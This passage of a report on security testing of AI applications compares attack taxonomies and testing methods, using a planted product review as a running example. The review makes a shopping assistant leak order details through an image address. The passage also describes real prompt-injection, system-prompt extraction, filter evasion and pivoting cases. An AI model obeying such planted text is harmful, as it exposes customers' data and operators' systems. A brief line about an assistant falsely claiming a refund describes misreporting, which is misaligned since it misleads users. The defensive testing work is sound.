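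ATLAS is most useful for attacks with many steps. One case study covers Lena, Lenovo's customer service assistant. Researchers used the public chat to make Lena produce a reply containing web code, which Lenovo's system stored in the chat history. When a human support agent opened the conversation, the agent's browser ran the code and sent the agent's session cookie to the researchers' server. Someone with that cookie could have accessed the support platform as that agent.

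MITRE breaks the case into eleven steps, only one of which is prompt injection. The others include the browser running the code, the theft of the cookie and its possible reuse. A retailer that sees the full sequence has reason to treat every model reply as untrusted text before showing it in the staff's browser. This is more dependable than adjusting the system prompt, which the retailer might do if it read only "direct prompt injection" in a finding.

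NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) covers predictive systems, such as image classifiers, as well as generative ones. It classifies attacks by the type of system, the stage in the system's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities, access and knowledge. It groups goals by whether they violate the system's availability, integrity or privacy, and adds misuse for generative models.

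Prompt Injection (NISTAML.018) appears under all four of those headings, and Indirect Prompt Injection (NISTAML.015) appears under the first three. The codes can mislead because both begin with NISTAML.01, the code for availability violations. NISTAML.015 therefore looks like an attack that takes a service offline, even when the attacker has used it to steal an order. Citing the heading along with the code avoids this confusion.

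Willison (2024) objected to the previous edition of NIST's taxonomy treating jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection. The 2025 edition uses the more neutral section title "Direct Prompting Attacks", but Prompt Injection is still the only entry under misuse.

Cisco tried to classify security attacks and harmful content in a single scheme. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade et al., 2025) lists 19 objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques. It leaves out procedures, the exact steps and tools of an attack, because these change too quickly to catalogue.

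In Cisco's taxonomy, the first number in a technique's code identifies its objective. AITech-1.1, Direct Prompt Injection, and AITech-1.2, Indirect Prompt Injection, both fall under OB-001, Goal Hijacking. Each has subtechniques for manipulating instructions, for obfuscation and for attacks involving several agents. Data exfiltration is AITech-8.2, under OB-008, Data Privacy Violations. Chang and colleagues admit that a technique often serves objectives besides the one in its code. In some places the objective and the technique are the same, as with OB-002, Jailbreak, whose only technique is also called Jailbreak.

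Cisco's report also numbers some entries inconsistently. AITech-1.3 is Multi-Agent Prompt Injection in the main text but Goal Manipulation in the appendix. Anyone citing a Cisco code should use the appendix or the online version and include the entry's name.

Chang and colleagues justify Cisco's new framework by comparing it with others on seven chosen dimensions, and only Cisco's covers all seven. They mark MITRE's ATLAS "No" for multi-agent systems and tools. This is hard to reconcile with the agent and tool techniques MITRE had added some weeks earlier, although Cisco's narrower complaint about coordination among several agents may have been fair. They also write that ATLAS doesn't prescribe controls. The July 2026 release of ATLAS links techniques to mitigations. In one mitigation, testers plant fake secrets in data sources and try to extract them.

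### The planted review under seven schemes

None of these publishers has classified this attack, so the placements below are based on their definitions. "Depends on wording" means a tester would need to read the review to choose an entry.

| Scheme | Entries that fit | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Arcanum | Intent: Sensitive Data Exfiltration. Input: retrieved document. Evasion: link smuggling. Technique: depends on wording | Whether the application restricts images in replies |
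| HiddenLayer | Impact: confidentiality. Objective: user data exfiltration. Technique: depends on wording, perhaps with Indirect Visibility | The route from the review form to the prompt |
| Lasso Security | Technique: Instruction Smuggling. Intent: neither of the two discussed | The stolen order |
| CrowdStrike | Indirect injection. Prompting method: depends on wording | The attacker's goal |
| MITRE ATLAS | Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application, AML.T0093. RAG Poisoning, AML.T0070. Indirect or Triggered injection, AML.T0051.001 or .002. Data from AI Agent Tools, AML.T0085.001. LLM Response Rendering, AML.T0077 | How the wording persuaded the model |
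| NIST, by Vassilev and colleagues | Indirect Prompt Injection, NISTAML.015, under privacy compromises | The wording, and how the data left |
| Cisco, by Chang and colleagues | Indirect Prompt Injection, AITech-1.2, under Goal Hijacking. Data Exfiltration / Exposure, AITech-8.2, under Data Privacy Violations | Which control failed |

The schemes that cover delivery all classify the review as indirect, and those with a suitable category for the harm classify it as a loss of confidentiality or privacy. A retailer could merge reports from several testing firms using these two classifications without much trouble.

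Below it, the schemes classify the review differently. Arcanum treats the review as an input and Lasso treats planting it as a technique, while HiddenLayer mostly classifies the text itself rather than the route it took. HiddenLayer's Indirect Visibility covers attempts to manipulate retrieval or ranking, so it would apply if the attacker had written the review to come up in searches about kettles. That category describes how the review gets into the prompt, and the instruction inside the review would still need to be classified under a separate technique.

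Even within ATLAS, two careful people could classify the kettle review differently. It matches the definition of Indirect because it arrives from a data source, and Triggered because nothing happens until a customer asks about kettles. In one of MITRE's case studies, researchers emailed a Microsoft 365 user, and the Copilot assistant later retrieved the email and leaked data through an image address. MITRE classified that injection as Triggered. The kettle review is also Triggered by that precedent, although most of the field would call it a standard example of indirect injection.

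The taxonomies classify "jailbreak" even less consistently. Arcanum and Lasso treat it as an intent, MITRE as a technique, and Cisco as both an objective and a technique, so the retailer can't compare two suppliers' jailbreak totals.

Translating between taxonomies also loses detail permanently. For example, a tester might record an indirect injection with obfuscated text as Cisco's AISubtech-1.2.2. This becomes NISTAML.015 in NIST's scheme. Converting it back gives AITech-1.2 at best, which omits the obfuscation, so a developer would no longer know to check whether the filter decodes text.

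The choice of scheme also changes the counts. The kettle review is one technique in Lasso's scheme, two in Cisco's and five in ATLAS, so switching schemes can distort yearly totals even more than switching testers. Counting attacks instead of techniques avoids this, provided the tester keeps the original text and a short account of what happened alongside the codes.

MITRE's LLM Response Rendering is probably the most helpful single label in the table for fixing the application. A developer can use it to find where the browser loads an image from an address that the model wrote. Checking who owns the order wouldn't have stopped this attack, since the assistant looked up an order for its rightful owner.

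### Does the attacker's goal belong in the classification?

HiddenLayer holds that analysts can observe prompts and the system's behaviour but have to infer what the attacker wanted. Lu calls objectives interpretations of behaviour rather than features of a prompt. An attacker might use the same role-play to extract a system prompt, trigger a tool or produce forbidden content. If a scheme ties each method to one motive, the analyst has to guess the motive to record the method, and a wrong guess causes errors in the statistics on both. HiddenLayer's *About the APE Taxonomy* therefore advises analysts to tag the behaviour first and infer an objective only when the context supports it.

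Arcanum starts from the attacker's goal because its intended user is a tester, who chooses that goal. Much of the dispute therefore comes from the taxonomies having different intended users. When HiddenLayer's own red team runs tests, it also defines success through impacts and objectives, then uses tactics and techniques to explore ways to achieve them. HiddenLayer also encourages people who submit a new technique to explain the attacker's intent.

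The claim that prompts rarely reveal intent seems too strong for planted text. Someone typing to the assistant can hide their goal and work toward it over ten messages. Someone who plants a review usually isn't there to steer the conversation, so they generally have to put their instructions in the review. An analyst who finds the kettle review can see that it tells the model to put the order details into an image address. The motive stays hidden and might be fraud, stalking or a bug bounty, but the retailer can fix the fault without knowing which.

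Classifying the supposedly observable side of an attack also requires inference. HiddenLayer defines Pretexting as the use of a fabricated scenario or justification. If someone claims in a prompt to be running a safety evaluation, an analyst can't tell from the text whether that is true. A genuine evaluator and an impostor could send identical words, but only the impostor would be pretexting, so applying the label requires a judgement about the sender's honesty.

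Unit 42, the threat research group at Palo Alto Networks, proposes a taxonomy based on impact, with categories such as guardrail bypass, information leakage and goal hijacking. An advantage of this approach is that analysts can often confirm the impact from a log or a payment record. The group reports success rates as high as 88% for certain attacks on certain models, though this figure depends on what counts as success. Impact is less helpful for classifying an attack that the application blocked, because the analyst has to estimate what would have happened.

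The attacker's goal should have its own field because, as Lu points out, different objectives need different mitigations. The retailer would respond to stolen orders by restricting images and to a drained token budget by enforcing a spending limit, even if the attacker used the same role-play in both cases. The record should also show whether the tester chose the goal, the outcome confirmed it, or an analyst inferred it. Cisco's codes make it unnecessarily hard to record the goal separately, because anyone who records AITech-1.2 also records Goal Hijacking, whatever the attacker wanted.

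### Which schemes can others reuse?

All of these schemes are free to read, but that doesn't give a company permission to copy the descriptions into a product or publish an altered version. Arcanum's CC BY 4.0 licence gives the clearest permission, and Executive Offense calls the Arcanum taxonomy completely open source.

ATLAS is practical to reuse because MITRE supplies it as structured data that software can read. MITRE's 2025 release statement allows unlimited distribution but also reserves all rights, so a team that wants to adapt the data should check the licence that comes with the file. NIST's catalogue is free, and NIST refers readers to separate copyright and licensing statements. Work by US federal employees usually has no copyright in the United States, but this catalogue also has authors from a university, Cisco and the UK's AI Security Institute.

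HiddenLayer keeps its taxonomy's structure in a public GitHub repository and reviews additions proposed by outsiders. Cisco's *Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework* is free to browse online, and Chang and colleagues hope that other practitioners will build on it. Neither a public repository nor that hope is a licence, so a company should get the terms in writing before it republishes either scheme. CrowdStrike offers its chart as a download and Lasso published its guide as a newsletter article, both without a stated licence, so they are best treated as free to read only.

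For most testers, stable names matter more than the licence. Testers can cite AML.T0051.001 in a finding without permission, but the client has to be able to look it up two years later. MITRE, NIST, Cisco and Arcanum all provide codes for this. A tester who uses HiddenLayer's names should add the date, because HiddenLayer renamed Templating to Response Priming in 2026 and an older report may use a label that its site no longer shows.

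## What does the seven-step assessment ask a tester to do?

Arcanum's taxonomy lists attacks, and Haddix's assessment method organizes the tester's work into seven steps, only one of which focuses on the model itself. The tester identifies the system's inputs, attacks the surrounding ecosystem, red-teams the model, attacks the prompt engineering, then the data, then the application, and finally pivots to other systems.

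The names of the seven steps have to be pieced together from several sources. Haddix advertised a "seven point methodology" for his two-day *Attacking AI* training in November 2025, based on Arcanum's assessments in the previous two years. The listing for Antisyphon Training's *Anti-Cast*, a free one-hour session with Haddix, uses the same phrase, but neither listing names the steps. The names come from summaries of his interview with the YouTube channel NetworkChuck, which put the number at six. Coconote leaves out the attack on the application. Video Highlight's *Hacking AI is TOO EASY (this should be illegal)* combines that attack with pivoting, and prompt engineering with data.

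Together the two summaries give seven steps. *Ai_threat_model_questions*, a page by the GitBook user hamcodes, groups questions about AI systems under seven matching headings in the same order, then adds an eighth on monitoring. The page doesn't credit Arcanum, but Haddix told South in *Hackers Cracked AI Security* that Arcanum offers threat-modelling questions for AI systems free on GitHub. The page is probably a copy of those questions, perhaps with the copyist's own notes. The public outline doesn't define what counts as a finding at each step, though the questions make it fairly easy to work out.

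### Finding the way in

In the first step, the tester lists every route by which text can reach the model. The questions cover web chat, mobile apps, email, uploaded files, scanned documents and connections to cloud storage. For each route, the tester records who can write to it, whether they have to log in and which checks the text passes through. Some routes are hard to spot from outside. For instance, a company might use a model to sort messages from its contact form without offering a chatbot.

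The tester reports a route as a finding if outsiders can write to it and the developers never treated it as an input to a model. Any other route only goes on the list, which the tester will need at every later step.

The second step covers the ecosystem of software and services around the model, including cloud hosting, the model's provider, the libraries that build prompts and call tools, and the dashboards where staff read logs. Much of this is ordinary infrastructure testing. The tester looks for unpatched components, exposed management consoles and outside companies that receive data. According to Video Highlight, Haddix often tests LangChain and LangGraph, two popular frameworks for building AI applications.

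A case from the security firm SRLabs supports doing this before prompting the model. The testers sent one malformed request to an AI application's server, without logging in or using prompt injection. The server returned a debugging page containing the administrator's username and password, a list of internal addresses and the full system prompt. Someone who had started with the chat window might have spent days extracting the same prompt.

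The second step therefore produces a diagram of the services, and it may also turn up some of the material that the tester would otherwise have to extract from the model.

### Testing the model and its instructions

The third step is red teaming in the narrow sense. The tester finds out which model the application uses, what its documented weaknesses are, and which jailbreak and injection techniques still work on it. Harmful output can be a finding in itself, but the useful result for the rest of the assessment is a short list of manipulations that work on this model, with a rough idea of how often each one works.

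The tester also studies the filters. Haddix described two kinds to South. A classifier assesses the intent of a conversation and ends the conversation if that intent conflicts with the system's purpose. A guardrail works more like a firewall and blocks certain kinds of prompt injection, sometimes by matching patterns and sometimes by using another language model. The type of filter affects how the tester tries to evade it. If a classifier analyzes the whole conversation, the tester may need a more plausible story instead of an encoding.

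In the fourth step, the tester attacks the prompt engineering (the developer's instructions and the way the application assembles them). The model has the system prompt in its context when it answers, so users can often get the model to repeat it (Thacker, 2025). The tester then searches the system prompt for passwords, API keys (the credentials one program uses to access another) and rules that nothing else enforces. Logs and debugging output can also leak the system prompt.

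A system prompt without secrets can still be informative. While Haddix was getting GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to make a magic card, the model revealed its system prompt. According to Video Highlight, the prompt included an instruction to emulate the user's emotions, which helped to explain why people found the model too agreeable. In a business application, the prompt might instead reveal the name of a tool or database, which the tester can use in the fifth step.

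Steps three and four overlap because both rely on prompt injection. To separate them, a tester can put faults the model would have in any application under step three, and faults in what this developer wrote under step four. This also helps the client, who can rewrite a system prompt the same day but may have to wait for the model's maker to fix the model.

### From the data to other systems

The fifth step covers the data that the application stores, retrieves and sends to the model. This includes data in vector databases, which store passages as lists of numbers so that software can find text with a similar meaning. The tester tries to extract information that the user shouldn't see and to insert information that the model will later trust, and counts success at either as a finding. The tester also notes which accounts the assistant uses to reach each store, because those accounts matter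 later.

In the sixth step, the tester examines the website or app and the services behind it, including their logins, permissions, rate limits and input checks. Penetration testers examined all of these long before language models. By now the tester knows what an attacker can make the model write or request, and can check whether ordinary code accepts it. The tester might find a service that acts on the model's request without checking the user's permission, or a page that runs code from the model's reply. Either flaw can give the attacker a session or token that works elsewhere.

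The last step is to pivot, which means using that access to reach further systems. In the usual sequence, as SpecterOps describes it, an attacker compromises an identity, works out what it can access, steals a token or session, and moves on to the next system. The tester tries to establish the blast radius, or how much an attacker could reach after one compromise. A complete route from a public input to a system the public should never touch is usually the most serious finding in the report.

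This step needs firm limits, since the next system may belong to another company that never agreed to a test. If the client allows the tester to continue, the tester starts again at step one, because the new system has its own inputs.

### The retailer's assistant in seven steps

A test of the retailer's assistant might produce the following (invented) results.

| Step | What the tester does | Possible finding | What the tester carries forward |
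|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Inputs | Traces every source of text in the prompt | Delivery notes reach the model unchecked | Three inputs: chat, reviews and delivery notes |
| 2. Ecosystem | Follows prompts and logs to outside services | Customers' conversations sit in a dashboard without two-factor login | A diagram of services and filters |
| 3. Model | Tries several techniques in the chat | Gradual escalation gets round a refusal | A technique that works |
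| 4. Prompt engineering | Extracts the system prompt | The thirty-day refund limit exists only in the prompt | The names and inputs of both tools |
| 5. Data | Plants a harmless test review and asks about the kettle from a second account | The assistant obeys the review | A way into other customers' conversations |
| 6. Application | Checks what the refund service and browser accept | The service refunds a four-month-old test order | The service account that issues refunds |
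| 7. Pivot | Checks what that account can open | It can read the whole customer database | A complete route for the report |

The third and fourth findings are serious mainly because of the sixth. Without the sixth, the tester would have found only that the assistant makes promises it can't keep, which is awkward for the retailer but costs less than paying refunds.

### The checklists and what they cost

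The "LLM DevOps Infrastructure Security Assessment Table" in Arcanum's early repository belongs with step two. The list of probes for web forms and endpoints (addresses where programs accept requests) belongs with step one. A probe can be a harmless question typed into a comments field. Ordinary form software would store the question, while a model might answer it.

The probes help a tester who has no inside information, while the threat-model questions, four under each heading, are for one who can talk to the developers. Under pivoting, for example, the tester asks whether the model connects to sensitive internal systems and what an attacker could reach from one compromised component. Haddix has long found such conversations useful. He told South about an early job at Exxon, where his team questioned the client about its architecture while waiting days for approved laptops.

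*Ai_enabled_app_defense_checklist*, published by hamcodes, has 23 main items under five headings: ecosystem, model, prompt, data and application. The headings match steps two to six, which suggests that the checklist also came from Arcanum, although hamcodes doesn't credit the firm there either. The best items are specific enough for two people to agree on whether an application meets them. For example, the developer shouldn't store API keys in system prompts, and tools should be read-only where possible. The retailer can make its order lookup read-only but not its refund function, which has to make changes to issue a refund.

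Other items are much weaker. A tester cannot honestly tick "Ensure no security vulnerabilities are latent", because a latent vulnerability is one that nobody has found. The advice to choose a leading model with strong guardrails may be sound, but it helps more with buying a model than with testing an application.

Haddix also gives away recordings of several talks that outline the method. Executive Offense's *Free AI Security Labs Update!* announces 71 free practice labs, in a collection that started as a list of links for his paying students.

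The detailed version of the assessment is part of Arcanum's live *Attacking AI* course, which cost $2,000 in September 2026. The last of the course's twelve modules contains the step-by-step guide and a "detailed checklist", but the syllabus doesn't show how much that checklist adds to the free ones. The note in Executive Offense on version 1.6.1 of the taxonomy doesn't mention the infrastructure table or the probes, so a team that relies on either should keep its own copy.

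### Cases from client work

Haddix illustrates the method with cases from Arcanum's tests of working systems, including four in the 2026 version of *Attacking AI*. He rarely names the clients, and he is the only source for most of the details. In the public accounts, he doesn't assign each case to a step, but most fit one fairly clearly.

The second step would reveal that one client had connected an agent to its sales records, support tickets, equipment database and internal wiki, and was sending all of this to an outside provider because the agent used OpenAI's models. In what may be the same case, Video Highlight attributes a leak of Salesforce data to poor communication between the engineering and security teams. Haddix told South that whether such a transfer is a fault depends on the company's appetite for risk, since many companies already trust Microsoft with their data. For this client,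 the finding is that nobody had deliberately decided to share the data.

Step four covers secrets in system prompts. According to daily.dev, Haddix extracted system prompts and API keys from AI systems at healthcare and automotive companies. In his newsletter, Executive Offense, he writes that he used prompt injection to get into internal systems at a healthcare company, and that leaked keys at another company gave access to Jira and Salesforce, which hold work tickets and customer records. A tester who uses a key this way has moved on to step seven.

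One client, a security company, had built a product that added context to security alerts and could search the internet. Arcanum's team used prompt injection to make the product's agent fetch data that the team controlled, which poisoned the system. This is a step five finding, and the client had not included this kind of attack in its threat model. Haddix told South that the attack wasn't complicated.

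A sales bot in Slack, a workplace chat service, involves several steps of the assessment. The bot drew customer data from various sources, didn't validate what it sent to other services, and had broader permissions than its job required. Step six would expose the missing validation, while the permissions problem falls under data in the defence checklist. According to Coconote, attackers could write notes and trigger attacks. Employees read notes in a sales system, so an outsider's text could reach internal staff through a record they trust. This fits Haddix and Miessler's discussion of the language model as a "delivery system" in AI Security Podcast's *The Future of AI Security is Scaffolding, Agents & The Browser* (2025).

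The simplest case needed no prompt injection. A client's web application sent its chat logs to the browser over a WebSocket, a connection that lets a server keep sending data. Anyone who opened the browser's developer tools could read other people's conversations as they arrived. Step six covers this, and following the defence checklist's item on verbose logging to WebSockets would have prevented it.

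Arcanum sells these tests, and Haddix presumably picks cases that make a good talk, so the cases can't show how common each fault is. According to a review at Conference Intel, the individual findings are well documented elsewhere, which makes the cases easy to believe, though less valuable as research.

### Why the model comes third

Several of these cases support testing the model only after the tester understands its surroundings. The WebSocket leak and the transfers to OpenAI would have existed even if nobody could manipulate the model. The first two steps also take fairly little effort, and they affect how the tester approaches the model. For instance, if the retailer's reviews aren't filtered, the tester can plant a review without the disguises.

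Testing the model still has to come before the steps that depend on steering it. Until a tester can make the assistant call the refund function with unusual values, they can't easily tell whether the refund service would accept those values from the assistant. Techniques that worked in step three save time in steps four and five.

It is harder to justify examining the application so late. A developer with the source code can often find out in ten minutes whether a permission check exists. If the order service has one that works, the tester can stop looking for clever ways to request a stranger's order through it. Under Ben Naim's approach, which starts from what the agent can cause to happen, the tester would look for this check first.

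Haddix's order makes the most sense for an outsider who has to learn about the system from its public side, as a real attacker would. When the client shares its code and diagrams, the tester should read the permission checks on the first day and use the results to decide how much effort to put into testing the model.

### What to drop when time is short

Suppose the retailer pays for five days. The tester could spend half a day each on the inputs, the ecosystem, the model and the prompt, one day on the data, a day and a half on the application, and the last half-day on pivoting. In that last step, the tester might list what each account and key gives access to, without trying to access all of it.

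The first thing to drop is a broad search for harmful output. Haddix doubts that developers can ever guarantee a model's safety with the current architecture. He told South that even a full set of layered defences "still only gets you to 98 percentile", which is more a figure of speech than a measurement. If he is right, a third day of proving that somebody can fool the model adds little to what the first morning showed. The tester needs a few reliable techniques to test the other layers, and the retailer can't retrain the model.

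The tester can also skip much of the ecosystem step if another team has recently tested the same servers. A conventional test may not have covered the model's provider or the places where prompts end up, so the tester should still check those.

It is a mistake to rush identifying the inputs, because any input missed at that stage will be missed in every later step. The priorities change for an assistant with no tools and no private data, such as a storytelling app for children. Most of the risk is in its output, so the tester should spend most of the week on the model.

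### What the seven steps leave out

In training-data poisoning, an attacker adds material to a model's training data so that the model behaves badly later. None of the seven steps clearly covers this. In devansh's *AI pentest scoping playbook*, the tester asks about it before the work begins. The threat-model questions cover only how the company secures its training data. The defence checklist mentions poisoning in its heading for the model, but no item under that heading addresses it. Haddix's paid course does list data poisoning under threat modelling.

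The omission matters little to a retailer that rents a finished model, because its tester can't inspect the maker's training data. It would matter if the retailer trained the model further on old customer conversations, because customers could then write some of the training data. Step five covers planted reviews, which are a separate problem.

The seven steps leave out monitoring because they follow an attacker, and attackers don't usually check whether their target's monitoring works. The eighth heading in hamcodes covers it with questions about how the company detects attacks, analyses its logs and keeps up with new techniques. The tester can add a basic check with almost no extra work by recording the time of each attack and asking the retailer afterwards which ones anybody noticed.

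Tools don't have their own step either. An outside tool belongs to the ecosystem, its description ends up in the prompt, its permissions come under data in the defence checklist, and its credentials matter for pivoting. Two testers who divide the steps between them could each assume the other has checked the refund function. Other methods cover some of this directly. Ajayi's method in *AI Red Teaming Methodology*, for example, lists tool use, memory, human oversight, and the supply chains for models and data among the things to test.

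A team that likes Haddix's order can keep it and add a page for each tool, where the tester records who can trigger the tool, which account it uses and what it can change.

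## How do other testing guides and checklists differ from the seven steps?

Haddix's seven steps follow an attacker from the first input to the last system they can reach. Other publishers organise the work as numbered tests, as stages of a contract, or by the points where an application can check text. They also require different amounts of proof before counting a surprising answer as a finding, and few set a clear standard.

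### Numbered tests in the OWASP AI Testing Guide

OWASP released version 1 of its AI Testing Guide in November 2025. Marco Morana and Matteo Meucci wrote the first draft. OWASP (2025) intends the guide for developers, architects, data analysts, researchers, auditors and risk officers. The guide covers trustworthiness, so it addresses bias, false answers and gradual loss of accuracy as well as attacks.

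After a chapter on threat modelling, the guide divides its tests among four layers. The repository from OWASP holds 32 of them.

| Layer | Tests | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Application | 14 | Prompt injection (AITG-APP-01), indirect prompt injection (AITG-APP-02), limits on agent behaviour (AITG-APP-06) |
| Model | 7 | Poisoned training sets (AITG-MOD-03), goal alignment (AITG-MOD-07) |
| Infrastructure | 6 | Resource exhaustion (AITG-INF-02), plugin boundary violations (AITG-INF-03) |
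| Data | 5 | Training data exposure (AITG-DAT-01), runtime exfiltration (AITG-DAT-02) |

A third-party adaptation, skills.cat's *OWASP AI Testing*, counts 44 tests, so a supplier who promises "the full OWASP guide" should list the codes.

The tests share a template. In the skills.cat adaptation, each test has an objective, an approach, indicators of a problem and a remedy. For the retailer, the test for indirect injection could have these contents:

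- Objective: find out whether text in a review can make the assistant act.
- Approach: plant a harmless instruction in a test review, then ask about the kettle from a second account.
- Indicator: the assistant looks up an order that nobody mentioned.
- Remedy: disable the order lookup in any conversation that includes reviews.

A numbered test is easy to repeat after each release, and the guide covers training-data poisoning, which the seven steps leave out. But none of the 32 test titles concerns moving from a compromised assistant to other systems. The kettle review that steals order details would fall under at least three tests (indirect injection, sensitive data leaks and runtime exfiltration), and if three people ran them separately, they might all miss the complete route. About ten of the tests, including those for explainability and dataset diversity, have little to do with attackers,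 so a penetration tester can reasonably leave them to somebody else.

Testers don't have to run the OWASP guide's numbered tests in order. Practical DevSecOps' *OWASP AI Testing Guide Explained* describes the method as threat-driven, which means that testers decide what could go wrong with the system and pick tests to match. *How to Use the OWASP AI Testing Guide to Pentest AI Applications*, from the security firm Astra, turns the guide into a sequence that starts with reconnaissance, goes on to the training data, the model and model theft, and ends with the supporting infrastructure. Haddix puts the infrastructure second. SRLabs got the system prompt from a server, which is a good reason to prefer Haddix's order.

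Astra also maps its guide to the Penetration Testing Execution Standard, an older seven-phase procedure for conventional tests. In the phase after a successful break-in, Astra mostly checks whether poisoned data survives retraining. Haddix would ask what else the compromised account can access, which is the more useful question for a retailer that rents its model.

### Four phases in the GenAI Red Teaming Guide

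OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) came out ten months earlier, in January. It has a wider audience that includes business leaders and risk managers, and it divides the work into four phases: model evaluation, implementation evaluation, system evaluation, and runtime evaluation of people and agents. Each phase has a checklist of about two pages.

The phases start with the model and work outwards. A team testing the retailer's assistant might first test what the bare model will output, then the system prompt and filters, then the order and refund services, and finally how customers, staff and the agent interact. According to Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, testers look at the risks from three perspectives: security for the operator, and safety and trust for the users. These perspectives cover harms that a test for break-ins alone would miss. If the assistant wrongly promises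 a customer a refund, nobody has broken in and the retailer has lost no money, but the customer may already have bought another kettle, expecting the refund.

Starting with the model makes sense for a company that hasn't yet chosen one. For a finished application, Haddix's order is usually better.

OWASP has since added a GenAI Red Teaming Manual, which its *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation* page lists alongside the older guide. The manual's eight phases follow an engagement from start to finish. NeuralTrust, an AI security vendor, describes the first phase as planning and scoping, in which the team sets objectives, brings together people with the right skills and agrees on rules.

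### Hacken's method and its negative controls

The security company Hacken publishes the method its engineers use. Ajayi, one of those engineers, updated it to version 1.1 on 30 October 2026. The method has three phases: planning, execution, and reporting with follow-up.

Before the test begins, Ajayi asks the client for diagrams of the architecture and data flows, a staging environment with test accounts and synthetic data, and a list of outside providers. The client also supplies every system prompt, the versions of the model and its filters, an inventory of tools with their permissions, and enough logging to trace an action back to its cause. The client must also list security invariants, which are conditions that must always hold. The retailer might write, "The shop never refunds an order after thirty days, whatever the assistant requests."

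Many companies have probably never written such a list, and just trying to write one can expose a problem. If the retailer's product manager and its refund team disagree about who may approve a late refund, the assistant's developers presumably guessed.

In Ajayi's execution phase, testers map the system, look for weaknesses, exploit them safely, repeat and compare the results, and assess the impact. The search for weaknesses covers eleven areas, including retrieval, tool permissions, MCP, memory and ordinary web flaws. Most of Haddix's steps two to seven would fit within this search. Ajayi does not order the areas, so the choice depends on the risks the client and tester identified during planning.

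The strictest part is the treatment of evidence. Besides repeating relevant attacks, testers compare them with a benign baseline and with negative controls, which are trials that leave out the supposed cause. Suppose the tester plants a review, asks about the kettle from a second account, and sees the assistant look up that customer's latest order. To check whether the injection worked, the tester replaces the planted review with an ordinary one and asks again. If the assistant still looks up the order, perhaps because it does so at the start of every chat, the planted review didn't cause the lookup.

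Ajayi also tells testers not to infer damage from the model's words. An assistant that writes "I have refunded £40" may have refunded nothing, so the tester has to check the payment record. A result remains a "candidate", not a finding, until someone has validated its preconditions, impact and reproducibility. A jailbreak counts as a security vulnerability only if it crosses an agreed boundary or enables concrete harm. When a developer says a fix is in place, the issue's status is "remediation claimed". It becomes "resolved" only after the original attack and relevant variations have failed in an independent check.

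These rules protect the retailer from a report full of odd chatbot answers. But Ajayi leaves the number of repeats and the success threshold to each contract, so two tests that both follow version 1.1 can apply quite different standards.

### Questions to settle before a test

Ajayi's planning rules and Astra's advice on scoping cover most of what the retailer and its tester should agree on before anyone sends a prompt:

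- Will the tester see the source code and prompts (a white-box test), some of the design and the logs (grey-box), or only the public site (black-box)?
- Does the test run on the live shop or on a copy? On the live shop, real customers might read the planted review.
- Which accounts will the tester use? With only one, the tester can't show that a planted review affects anybody else.
- Does anyone retrain the model on customers' conversations or reviews, and may the tester try to poison that training?
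- Which outside companies run the model or store its logs, and have they agreed to the test?
- What must the assistant never do, whatever text it reads?
- How much may the tester spend on tokens, who can stop the test, and who removes the planted reviews afterwards?

Astra warns that badly scoped tests often miss the largest risks, such as poisoning through a feedback loop, so the question about retraining needs a definite answer, even if it is no. Ajayi adds that scanning tools may send prompts and data to an outside service, and that the tester may use them on client material only if the contract explicitly allows it.

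### NVISO's three checkpoints

NVISO, whose chatbot example showed the limits of fixed test prompts, offers a shorter method. In *Attack surfaces and the checkpoint flow*, Bahmad (2026) imagines a team that has thoroughly tested a support bot's chat window and scanned its replies for secrets. Someone with access to the knowledge base then adds a document containing a hidden instruction, and the bot obeys it when a user asks an ordinary question. The team had never tested the text that the application fetches between the user's question and the bot's reply.

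Bahmad therefore places tests at three checkpoints. At input, the application checks logins, message length, request rates and known attack phrases. At processing, it checks whether each passage it is about to give the model comes from the right customer's data, whether any passage resembles an instruction, and whether the values in a tool call come from the session instead of from retrieved text. At output, it looks for secrets, forbidden markers and unsafe tool calls. Bahmad thinks red teams skip the processing checkpoint more often than the other two.

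The planted kettle review is a hard case for this scheme. The customer's question is harmless, so it passes the input checks. The review passes the data ownership check because reviews are public and belong in every customer's search results. A filter for instruction-like text might stop it, but might also block genuine reviews that say things like "ignore the manual and descale it with vinegar". An output detector strict enough to block the customer's own order details would also block the assistant's normal replies about orders. The retailer would still need a rule about which image addresses the browser may load.

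Bahmad's sample code also doesn't match the text's description of the processing check. The check is supposed to catch a malicious document before it reaches the prompt, but the code calls the model first and checks the retrieved passages afterwards, so a developer who copied it wouldn't keep malicious documents out of the prompt.

The three checkpoints are still a quick and useful way to review a test plan. The tester lists every input and writes down which test examines its text on arrival, in the assembled prompt, and in the model's reply. For the retailer's reviews, the entry for the assembled prompt would probably be blank. Bahmad doesn't rely on the checkpoints alone for payments or emails, and also recommends approval outside the model.

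### The methods side by side

| Method | Written for | Unit of work | Order | Retrieval and agents | Evidence required | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arcanum's seven steps | Penetration testers | A part of the system | From inputs to pivoting | Retrieval in step five, tools across several steps | No public standard | Detailed version comes with a paid course |
| AI Testing Guide, by OWASP | Developers, auditors, risk officers | A numbered test | Depends on the threat model | Tests for indirect injection, embeddings and agent limits | Indicators for each test | Open source, with terms in the repository |
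| GenAI Red Teaming Guide, by OWASP | Security staff, engineers, managers | A phase | From the model outwards | Agents in the runtime phase | A checklist for each phase | Free download, check the terms before reuse |
| Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026, by OWASP | Developers, architects, security staff | A risk | By rank | One entry on vector search, one on excessive agency | None, since it isn't a test | Free download, check the terms before reuse |
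| Hacken's method, by Ajayi | Hacken's engineers and clients | An engagement | Plan, attack, report | Both, with MCP and memory | Verified effects, run counts, negative controls | Hacken holds the rights and forbids copying without credit |
| NVISO's checkpoints, by Bahmad | Teams that build and test AI systems | A check on text | Input, processing, output | Retrieved text and tool values at processing | A pass or fail for each check | None stated |

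These methods are more compatible than their different structures suggest. A tester could take the planning questions and the standard of evidence from Hacken, attack in Haddix's order, and label the tests with OWASP's codes so that the retailer can repeat them. The methods differ mainly on when to test the model, and the answer depends mostly on whether the application already exists.

### The Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026

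OWASP's Top 10 is the document that a retailer's managers are most likely to know. The August 2026 edition has these entries, with an example of each from the retailer's assistant:

| 2026 | Risk | 2025 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
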